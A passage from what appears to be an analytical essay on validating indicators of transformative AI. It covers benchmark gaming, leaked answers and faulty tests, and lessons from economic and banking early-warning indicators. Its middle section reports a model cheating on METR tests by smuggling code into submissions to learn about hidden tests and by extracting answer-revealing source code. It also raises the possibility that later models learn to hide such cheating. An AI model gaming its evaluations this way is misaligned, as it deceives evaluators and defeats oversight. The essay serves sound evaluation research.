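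The indicator's absence is still almost as reassuring as before, because this kind of gaming adds false alarms without hiding anything. If the indicator doesn't appear, her probability falls to 1.8%, compared with 1.2% before the gaming. But an AI system may also perform below its real ability when tested, which makes the indicator's absence less reassuring.

Merely suspecting that developers have gamed an indicator makes it much less informative. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that they have, she should use a false-alarm rate of 25%, halfway between the rates with and without gaming. A signal then raises her probability only to about 29%. Developers who did nothing wrong lose credibility too, so they have a good reason to let outsiders check their results.

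### When developers do the gaming

Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which a developer's involvement made a score hard to trust. One involved LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the version it released to the public.

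The votes were real, but people had cast them for a different model. They were also weak evidence of ability, since a friendly and confident answer can beat a more accurate one. A forecaster who used the ranking to judge how far AI had advanced would have been misled for both reasons.

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test.

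OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't show that it trained o3 on them. But nobody outside the company could rule it out, so forecasters could suspect gaming but couldn't confirm it. OpenAI could easily have avoided part of this problem by disclosing the arrangement from the start.

### When the answers leak and the tests are faulty

A benchmark can also stop being informative without anybody trying to game it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

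SWE-bench Verified was a safety indicator as well as a way to advertise models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of how the company judged whether a model had reached "medium" risk for autonomy. To build it, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three people checking each one, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

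In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A forecaster could have attributed this to slower progress in AI programming, but faults in the remaining problems could also have held scores down. To check, OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of those 138 problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

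Since OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models were already close to this limit on what they could score honestly, which probably explains much of the apparent slowdown.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a later version of the software, including a feature that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

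To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This can happen without bad intentions, because the problems come from public code that many companies use for training.

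Leaked answers and faulty tests are worse together than separately. A faulty test may fail a correct fix from a model that has never seen the problem but pass a model that has memorized the original fix, so the model that is worse at programming can rank higher. Near the top of the scale, a few extra points may be better evidence of what was in a model's training data than of its programming ability, which is the extremal pattern that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

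OpenAI competes on these rankings, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also adopted it for a public dashboard, hoping it would give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

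OpenAI audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a process relying mostly on AI agents found 200 broken problems, while human engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct fixes, as before, and others accepted incomplete ones.

The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 problems. Even on the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests, lucky guesses and remembered answers could all explain this.

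Still, some of the rise was real. Broken problems could account for at most 34 of the 57 points, even if models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 23 points came from sound problems, although models may have memorized some of those answers too. A forecaster who ignored the benchmark would have missed a real improvement, but she couldn't have used the benchmark to determine how large it was.

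### When the AI system does the gaming

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed it by copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

The clearest measurement of this problem comes from METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

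The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest. At the growth rates METR has measured, time horizons take 13 to 29 months to grow that much. If the lowest value is right, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, as Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the highest is right, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of work.

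None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with weeks of engineering it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out makes the estimate nearly meaningless, because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR.

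The best choice depends partly on the target event. Someone who wants to know when AI can be trusted with a long research project should lean towards the lowest figure, since a researcher who fakes her results hasn't done the research. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the cheating is evidence of a relevant skill, because attackers also find and exploit flaws in computer systems.

METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. It also noted that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers might get different rates.

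The rate of detected cheating has the same weakness as an indicator. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models are caught cheating much less often, they may have become more honest, or they may have learned to hide it. OpenAI avoids training its models to make their written reasoning look innocent, partly to reduce the pressure on them to conceal their intentions. This protects the reasoning's value as an indicator.

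### Defences and what they cost

Testers can keep their questions private, which stops the answers from leaking into training data by accident. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind passwords and adding marker strings so developers can filter them out of training data. It also praises tests that experts write from scratch and trained reviewers grade, but says these take a lot of resources.

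Keeping a test private makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find. Engineers could identify the flaws in SWE-bench because they could read the problems. Privacy also doesn't protect a test from a developer that has paid for access, as in the FrontierMath case, or from a model that breaks into the marking software.

Another way to deal with leaks is to replace the questions regularly, before memorised answers can help much. Sarma and colleagues mention tests that add new questions every month and others that generate them at the moment of testing. But it is hard to renew tests as fast as models improve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12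 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. The test was still informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but the institute had hoped to use it for much longer. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time.

Using several different kinds of measures makes gaming harder because a developer has to inflate its results on all of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

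Suppose the forecaster who started at 10% sees a high score on the gamed test, which raises her probability to 20%. She then checks an ungamed trial of real work with the original error rates of 10%. If AI passes the trial too, her probability rises to about 69%. If it fails, her probability drops to under 3%. This assumes that the two results are independent. A second coding benchmark built from the same public software would add much less information, since the same leaks could raise both scores. Having several measures also makes it easier for people to quote whichever one suits them, so forecasters should decide beforehand how much weight to give each.

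Independent scoring prevents a company from choosing flattering conditions or submitting a special model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 because it relied on software that rival developers couldn't use. The ARC Prize Foundation had also published the much lower score from its standard harness, so readers could see how much difference the software made.

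Independent testers usually need the company's cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

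The most drastic defence is to keep the indicator secret. If an agency tracked a measure without telling AI companies which one, they could not deliberately optimise for it. Accidental leaks and faulty tests would still be problems.

A secret indicator wouldn't meet Dafoe's requirement that targets be publicly observable. Forecasting platforms couldn't ask questions about it, companies couldn't point out mistakes in it, and citizens would have to take the agency's word that it had moved. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that people already have to rely on METR's judgment of Anthropic's redacted evidence more than METR considers ideal. An agency could recover some credibility by giving its list of indicators to an auditor and publishing it a few years later. That would show that officials hadn't picked the indicators afterwards to fit their conclusions, but it wouldn't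 help anyone who had to make decisions before the list was published.

For most purposes, combining private questions, outside scorers and some evidence from real work seems better than full secrecy. The public still has figures to check, and each part covers some of the others' weaknesses.

### Pursuing a target and faking it

Moore's law became a target and stayed informative for decades. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady pace. By 1994, the American semiconductor industry was basing its plans on his observation, and companies, investors and governments coordinated around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The Indian Express reports that the law held for more than 50 years.

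Moore's law stayed informative after chipmakers made it a target, and the target sped up the growth in components per chip. The popular version of Goodhart's law would have predicted that the measure would soon fail. It held up because chipmakers had no easier way to double the count than to double the components, and customers and competitors could examine the chips.

Even so, Moore's law became a worse guide to some of the things people cared about, although no one had faked anything. In the mid-2000s, processors' clock speeds largely stopped rising while the number of components kept growing, so anyone who had used the law to predict how fast an ordinary program would run would have been too optimistic.

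Companies can likewise raise an AI indicator by improving what it measures or by faking the improvement. Training models to plan better and correct their own mistakes can raise their time horizons by making them able to do longer tasks, whereas a model that steals the answers raises its score without gaining that ability. Between these extremes, a company may train a model intensively on software tasks that resemble METR's. The higher score then reflects real improvement at such tasks, but the improvement may not extend to other work.

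An indicator is more likely to stay informative as a target if the easiest way to reach it requires the ability or change that matters. A company can't use a gigawatt of electricity for AI without building enormous data centres. Companies report the share of their code that AI writes, but they can raise that share by having AI write code nobody needs. Test scores fall between these two, and how easy they are to fake depends on the precautions taken.

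An indicator can become easier to fake as AI improves. Earlier models mostly had to solve a programming task to pass its test, because they weren't good enough to break the test. For a model skilled at finding security flaws, breaking the test may be easier than solving the task. Testers therefore have to check whether an indicator is still hard to fake each time they use it on a more capable system.

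An indicator that companies pursue honestly can also mislead forecasters about timing. Investors follow METR's chart closely, and AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping it rising, according to The Indian Express. That money buys computing power, so the chart may help bring about the progress it tracks. But if companies concentrate on software because that is what the chart covers, AI might complete month-long software projects years before it can do comparable work in other fields. A forecaster who expected both abilities to arrive at about the same time would predict transformative AI too early.

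## Whether an indicator can be validated before the event

An indicator can be bad even if nobody has gamed it. The usual test is to count how often it appeared before the target event, how often the event happened without it, and how often it appeared but the event did not follow. No indicator of transformative AI has a complete record of this kind, because transformative AI has not happened.

AI's history can discredit an indicator that keeps appearing too early. For example, anyone who took superhuman chess in 1997 as a sign that machines were about to transform society got a false alarm. But this history covers decades when transformative AI was not near, so it can't show how reliably an indicator will appear when transformative AI is near.

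Direct predictions of when advanced AI will arrive have a poor record too. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and earlier failed forecasts.

### How economists score an indicator

Recessions recur, so economists can compare an indicator with many of them. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described the ideal indicator, which would cover at least half a century and turn before every recession by the same interval, preferably six months. Real indicators fall short of this. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, therefore gave each of 122 American economic series a score out of 100, using six criteria. The weights appear in their *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators* (1967):

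| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | The series measures something with a known role in recessions and recoveries |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Statisticians measure it well and have done so for a long time |
| Conformity | 20% | It has risen in past expansions and fallen in past recessions |
| Timing | 20% | It has turned before (or with, or after) the economy by a consistent interval |
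| Smoothness | 10% | A change of direction is rarely just noise |
| Currency | 10% | The figures come out quickly |

Under conformity, a series loses points for false alarms, which are extra turns that matched nothing in the economy. If the series has made E extra turns and the economy has turned T times, the series gets 80 × (0.25 − E / T) points out of a possible 20. If the economy has turned 20 times, one extra turn reduces the score to 16 points and five reduce it to zero.

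An AI indicator can't be scored on conformity or timing, which make up 40% of the total. It could score well on the rest, although a series needs 50 years of data for full marks on length. METR's time horizons, which go back to 2019, would get 2 points out of 20.

An indicator's average lead time can be misleading when it is based on only a few past events. In Moore and Shiskin's data, unemployment among married men began to rise an average of 15 months before the economy peaked, but that average came from only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The much longer series for all workers suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months. A government that relied on the 15-month figure would probably have had almost a year less to prepare than it expected.

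Moore and Shiskin gave little weight to any indicator, however good its record, unless it measured something with a key role in the business cycle. They reasoned that an indicator is more likely to keep working if its behaviour can be explained. This is encouraging for AI, because forecasters can judge the explanation for an indicator even though they can't yet check its record.

### When a good record stops helping

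Economic indicators with long records can still fail. The Conference Board, an American business research group, combines ten measures in its Leading Economic Index. The group's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) forecast a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. More than a year later, its *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* still forecast that the economy would shrink in the middle of 2024, but no recession came.

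The Conference Board withdrew the signal in February 2024, even though the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row (Reuters, 2024). It explained that six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The index had also fallen more slowly, by 3.0% in that time compared with 4.1% in the six months before. A reader who watched only whether the index was falling would have thought the warning still stood. Anyone who wants to score an indicator later has to write down in advance what counts as a signal and what cancels it.

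The Sahm rule, another well-known indicator, failed that year. It signals a recession when unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It gave a signal in July 2024 and stopped in October. Ryan Boyle, an economist at Northern Trust, told Fortune (2024) that this seemed to be the rule's first false alarm. Temporary employment had also been falling since early 2022 without a fall in permanent jobs. Boyle said this was because more people now take temporary jobs by choice, so a fall in these jobs no longer means what it used to.

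How much should one failure matter? Suppose an indicator has given eight signals, all of them correct. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives

probability that the next signal is correct = (correct signals + 1) / (all signals + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an indicator's next signal will be correct as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of correct signals out of n so far. An indicator that has been right eight times out of eight gets 9/10, or 90%. One additional false alarm lowers the estimate to 9/11, or 82%, so the indicator is still useful. For an indicator with no record, the rule gives 50%, which is the assumption it starts from. People who disagree about an indicator of transformative AI are in this position, and there is no data yet that could outweigh their starting assumptions.

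### Hits and false alarms in banking

Banking crises are a closer comparison, because they are rare and governments need years to prepare for them. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, have tested indicators against crises in many countries.

Most of these indicators are quantities, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they give a signal. A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms, as in this invented example:

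| Threshold | Crises that it catches | Calm periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% |
| High | 50% | 5% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots catches against false alarms for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how good the indicator is without requiring a choice of threshold. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.85, which is the chance that a randomly chosen period before a crisis has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one.

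The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm, which nobody has measured. The BIS researchers therefore choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms per correct prediction among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) illustrates the choice with the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of lending to GDP is above its long-run trend. In Britain the gap was above 9 percentage points before the crises of 1991 and 2007. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis, and a threshold below 9 would only have added false alarms.

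Across all countries, Aldasoro (2018) finds that a threshold of 9 caught 24 of 30 crises, or 80%. The published figures imply false alarms in about 21% of calm periods. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.9. An official who thought there was a 10% chance of a crisis in the next three years should raise that estimate to about 30% after seeing the signal. That is a modest result for one of the best indicators in a field with decades of data. The ratio is also slightly overstated, because a crisis counts as caught if the gap crossed the threshold at any time in the three years before it.

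The crises also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the sample where Aldasoro could compare four indicators directly, 12 of the 19 crises belonged to the global financial crisis that began in 2007, so an indicator that happened to suit that crisis would appear to work in 12 cases.

### Timing and stability

A high AUC isn't enough to make an indicator useful. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, turn two practical requirements into statistical tests. On timing, the signal has to come early enough for a policy to take effect. On stability, it must not become less reliable as the crisis approaches, because officials prefer to act on a warning that persists. Aldasoro's figures show what these tests reveal:

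| Indicator | AUC 12 quarters before a crisis | 8 quarters before | 1 quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Debt service ratio (the share of income that goes on interest and repayments) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Property prices, relative to trend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Property prices are a useful warning sign two years before a crisis, but not just before it. As the crisis gets close, they tend to rise more slowly or fall, and an official can't tell whether this is the beginning of the crisis or a healthy correction.

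Several AI indicators could stop tracking progress just before a major change. Test scores stop rising once the test is saturated, and public measures of the best models would have no new data if companies stopped releasing those models. In both cases, a forecaster could mistake a failing indicator for a slowdown in AI.

A signal can also be scored as wrong because it comes too early. The credit-to-GDP gap often rises five to seven years before a crisis, and Aldasoro's method counts this as a false alarm, even though the gap correctly indicated that risk was building up. Anyone who scores AI indicators will also have to choose how soon the event must follow the signal. If an indicator appears in 2027 and transformative AI arrives in 2034, the signal counts as correct with a ten-year window but not with a three-year one.

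### Testing AI indicators on past jumps

Forecasters can test an AI indicator on smaller events that have already happened, but not on transformative AI itself. In a backtest, a researcher picks a past jump in AI's abilities, uses only the data available beforehand, and checks whether the indicator would have given a warning. She also has to check periods without a jump to find false alarms.

Backtests can make indicators look better than they are. Suppose a researcher tests 100 worthless indicators against three past jumps in AI capability, and each indicator has a 50% chance of rising before any given jump. About 12 of them will have a perfect record by luck. With 30 jumps, a perfect record by luck would be almost impossible, but AI has had few jumps that everyone would agree on.

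*On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* describes how researchers fitted models to a particular crisis, such as the Asian crisis of 1997, after it had happened. The models explained that crisis well but often failed on new data. The remedy is to test an indicator on events that played no part in choosing it, as Klein and Moore did in *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* with data from the United States and nine other countries. AI has no comparable set of independent cases, because the leading companies use similar methods and release models in response to each other.

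It is also hard to say what counts as a jump. Suppose a model fails a ten-step task if it gets any step wrong. If it does each step correctly 80% of the time, it completes only 11% of the tasks. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 98% it completes 82%. The model's accuracy on each step has improved steadily, but anyone who scores only finished tasks sees a jump. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly were found to improve smoothly once researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the right answer. A backtest could therefore credit an indicator with predicting a jump that came from the scoring.

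Noise can make it unclear whether a prediction was right, even when the event is recent and precisely defined. METR's trend since 2019 would have predicted a time horizon of six or seven hours for the next leading model in early 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. But that estimate was so uncertain that the prediction might have been right.

### Making a record in the laboratory

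Researchers can get around the shortage of events by creating their own. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained many small language models and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "Ana Silva" has appeared once and "Ana" appears again, a model with this skill predicts "Silva".

Researchers already knew that another mechanism tends to form first, a part of the network that looks back at the previous word. Howe used the formation of this mechanism as the warning. He trained 30 models with the same settings and different random starting points, used half of them to work out how long the skill usually took to follow the warning, and predicted an interval for each of the others. He then fixed the rule and tried it on new models with different settings. Each interval was supposed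 to contain the right answer about 90% of the time:

| What was different about the models | Intervals that contained the right answer |
|---|---|
| Only the random starting point | 15 of 15 |
| A wider network and less repetition in the training text | 10 of 10 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) | 5 of 5 |

The last row uses a different rule, because the original one assumed a fixed gap between the warning and the skill. Howe found that halving the learning rate more than doubled that gap. The ratio stayed roughly constant, with the skill arriving at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning. If the warning comes at step 5,000, the revised rule predicts the skill at about step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800.

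Howe also built 33 cases in which the skill could not appear, for instance because the training text contained no repetition. Such cases let a researcher count false alarms directly, and they are what forecasters of transformative AI lack most. In ten of them, he designed the language so that looking back at the previous word was useful for another reason. The simple warning gave a false alarm in all ten. A stricter warning, which also required early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in any of the 33 cases.

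Lead time needs its own score, separate from accuracy. Training loss, the ordinary measure of a model's prediction errors, ranked the models from earliest to latest as accurately as the mechanism did. But its typical warning was 50 training steps, compared with 975 for the mechanism.

These results are impressive for such a small project, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms in 33 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. A method whose intervals were right only 70% of the time would still get all five right about one time in six. Howe worked alone and recorded his predictions in his own public repository, and no outside body held a copy.

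Howe states that the work does not show that the method applies to the most advanced models. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A company also trains each of its leading models only once, so it has no set of similar runs to calibrate on and no version with the ability deliberately blocked. Even a method that overcame these problems would only predict when a model learns something, and predicting when society changes would require much more.

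### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

Forecasters can also build a track record on real events that come sooner than transformative AI. A single forecast proves little, but over many forecasts, events that someone gives a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time.

Recent forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. The UK's AI Security Institute underestimated how soon a model would break into its simulated company network, and the METR researcher underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, but Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 he had pushed back his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

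These cases can't show whether forecasters tend to be too cautious or too bold, because people remember the surprising ones. A fair test needs a complete list of questions fixed in advance and a simple rule for comparison, such as "last year's trend continues". Forecasters need to beat that rule to show that they know more about AI than anyone could learn by extending the trend.

Checking short-term forecasts tests the forecasters more than the indicators. Someone could perfectly predict AI systems' test scores for next year even if those scores had little to do with transformative AI.

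### Checking promised updates

The conditional forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues collected allow a different check. Once an event has happened or its deadline has passed, someone can ask the participants whether they changed their forecasts as they said they would.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance and says that a certain event would raise it to 15%. The event happens, and she now says 7%. She may have discovered that the event means less than she expected, other news may have reassured her, or she may be reluctant to change her mind. One case can't show which explanation is right, but a pattern across many people and events could. If people usually change their forecasts by only a fifth as much as they predicted, readers should reduce the published scores for how informative each event would be.

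The researchers could run this check before 2030, when the study's questions begin to reach their deadlines, because AI has arguably already met the criteria for the "deceptive AI" event. They could ask participants now whether the event raised their estimates of the risk as much as they had expected. If most said that they hadn't noticed it, or that it wasn't what they had meant, that would be useful evidence about how the questions work.

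However, this tests only whether people follow their own rules. An astrologer may update exactly as she promised when Mars enters Capricorn.

### Agreement between unlike indicators

Different kinds of evidence can partly check each other, and this has helped in banking. Aldasoro tested a rule that gives a warning only if debt is high and property prices have boomed within the previous three years. When debt was measured by the debt service ratio, requiring a property boom cut false alarms from about 15% of calm periods to 8%. The rule still caught about two-thirds of crises because it also used a lower threshold for debt.

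The wording "at some point in the previous three years" matters because property prices often stop rising before a crisis. A rule that required both signals at the same moment would have stopped warning of a crisis just when officials needed it. AI indicators are also likely to move at different times, with spending on data centres first, then test scores, and revenue or productivity later, so a forecaster shouldn't dismiss rising test scores just because productivity hasn't moved yet.

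Sarma and colleagues prefer combining several imperfect signals to relying on one definitive measure. They warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If the predictions of a company's chief executive, a forecasting website and a survey of researchers all shift to earlier dates in the same month, the cause may be a single product launch. Electricity use, the quality of finished software and an independent trial of AI on real work would be a better combination, because they could easily have given different results.

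Economists could count how many false alarms they removed by combining indicators into one rule. Researchers cannot do this for transformative AI, so they can only infer from other fields that combining AI indicators helps.

### Whether short-range success carries over

All these substitutes use events that are nearer or smaller than transformative AI, so their value depends on whether success on those events carries over to it. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives several reasons to doubt that it does. One is that people who forecast over short periods learn to expect slow change, because things usually change more slowly than they first expected. This improves their scores on questions about next year, but could make their forecasts badly wrong over 20 years.

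A forecaster who always predicts no change will look good until the change comes. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Ana correctly says 2% every year, while Ben says 0%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Ana's penalty in a year without a catastrophe is 0.02² = 0.0004 and Ben's is zero. Ben therefore has the better record until the catastrophe, when Ana's penalty is 0.98² = 0.9604 and his is 1. There is a 60% chance that 25 years will pass without a catastrophe, in which case Ben would still have the better score even though his forecasts were wrong.

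The same problem affects indicators of transformative AI. One that never gives a signal has so far had no false alarms and no misses.

Prevention also makes an indicator hard to validate. If a government acts on an indicator's warning and averts the danger, the record shows a warning with no event after it. Sempere points out that a forecaster could instead estimate what would happen if nobody acted, but then no judge could resolve the question.

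Evidence about long-range forecasting is thin and mixed. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock's conclusion from 2015 that experts' accuracy in his research declined towards chance about five years out. A 2023 study found that experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. That score means little unless we know how often those features changed. If only 8% of the events happened, someone who gave a probability of 8% every time would also score about 0.07.

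Good short-range forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expected AI to bring large changes, while the superforecasters the Forecasting Research Institute recruited were much more sceptical. Both groups included good forecasters, so a reader can't settle the disagreement by trusting whoever has the best record.

Dafoe hoped that some near-term targets depend on the same causes as distant ones, so that success in forecasting them would carry over. Sempere's objections don't rule this out, but they suggest when it is likely to be true. A forecaster who did well because she understood how computing power turns into better models has learned something that may still matter in ten years, unlike one who did well by expecting announced plans to slip. Organisers can't tell the two apart by scores alone, so they should also ask forecasters for their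 reasons and check those. Howe's results also suggest that understanding the causes helps, since his warning worked best when he based it on an understanding of how the skill forms, and his fixed gap failed as soon as the pace of training changed.

Even so, a good record on a nearer event says much less about transformative AI than people might expect. Suppose a test has proved 90% accurate at showing when AI can automate most AI research, with false alarms 10% of the time. For that event its likelihood ratio is 9. Now suppose such automation would have happened in 80% of cases where transformative AI is near and in 30% of cases where it isn't. If the test is related to transformative AI only through automated research, then:

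P(signal | near) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(signal | not near) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

A positive result on the test of automated research has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 for transformative AI, which raises a forecaster's probability from 10% to 19%. A perfect test would raise it only to 23%. These figures assume that research would be automated in 80% of cases where transformative AI is near and 30% of cases where it isn't. If the second figure were 5%, the original, imperfect test would raise the probability to 37%. All three percentages are judgments that can't yet be checked against any record, and they affect the answer more than any further improvement in the test would.

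## Whether an indicator should trigger action by itself

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about an indicator long before anyone can fully validate it. Some people think that waiting for a convincing sign means acting too late. Others want AI developers to promise in advance what they will do when a model gains a particular ability. Still others think an indicator should only lead people to reconsider their plans.

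### Waiting for a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues against waiting. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. But in five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

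Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to appear calm, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving.

He argues that AI will produce many warning signs, but none that will serve as an alarm. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Sometimes they are right, and he thinks they mostly were about chess. Experts may not recognise the signs either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

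He also suggests a way for people to check their reasons for waiting. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else gives the same probability and agrees that it is time to act. If she would then act without hesitation, she was held back by worry about other people's opinions rather than by uncertainty.

Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but doubts that they need an alarm. People often ignore real alarms. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing as well. She thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people speak up early, which makes speaking up less embarrassing for everyone else.

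Grace does think alarms might help in one way, by giving a cautious person something more objective to point to than her own judgment. An AI indicator could do the same for an engineer who wants to stop an experiment and has to justify the delay to her managers.

Events in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Huang and Marcus disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, so even very capable AI did not produce a sign that everybody accepted. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer without waiting for anyone to settle the question, which is closer to Grace's account.

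Yudkowsky mainly criticizes waiting for an alarm that nobody has specified. He writes that if aliens were going to land in thirty years, anyone who planned to do nothing today ought to have a schedule of what to do later, and when. Capability thresholds are an attempt to write part of that schedule for AI.

### Promising a response in advance

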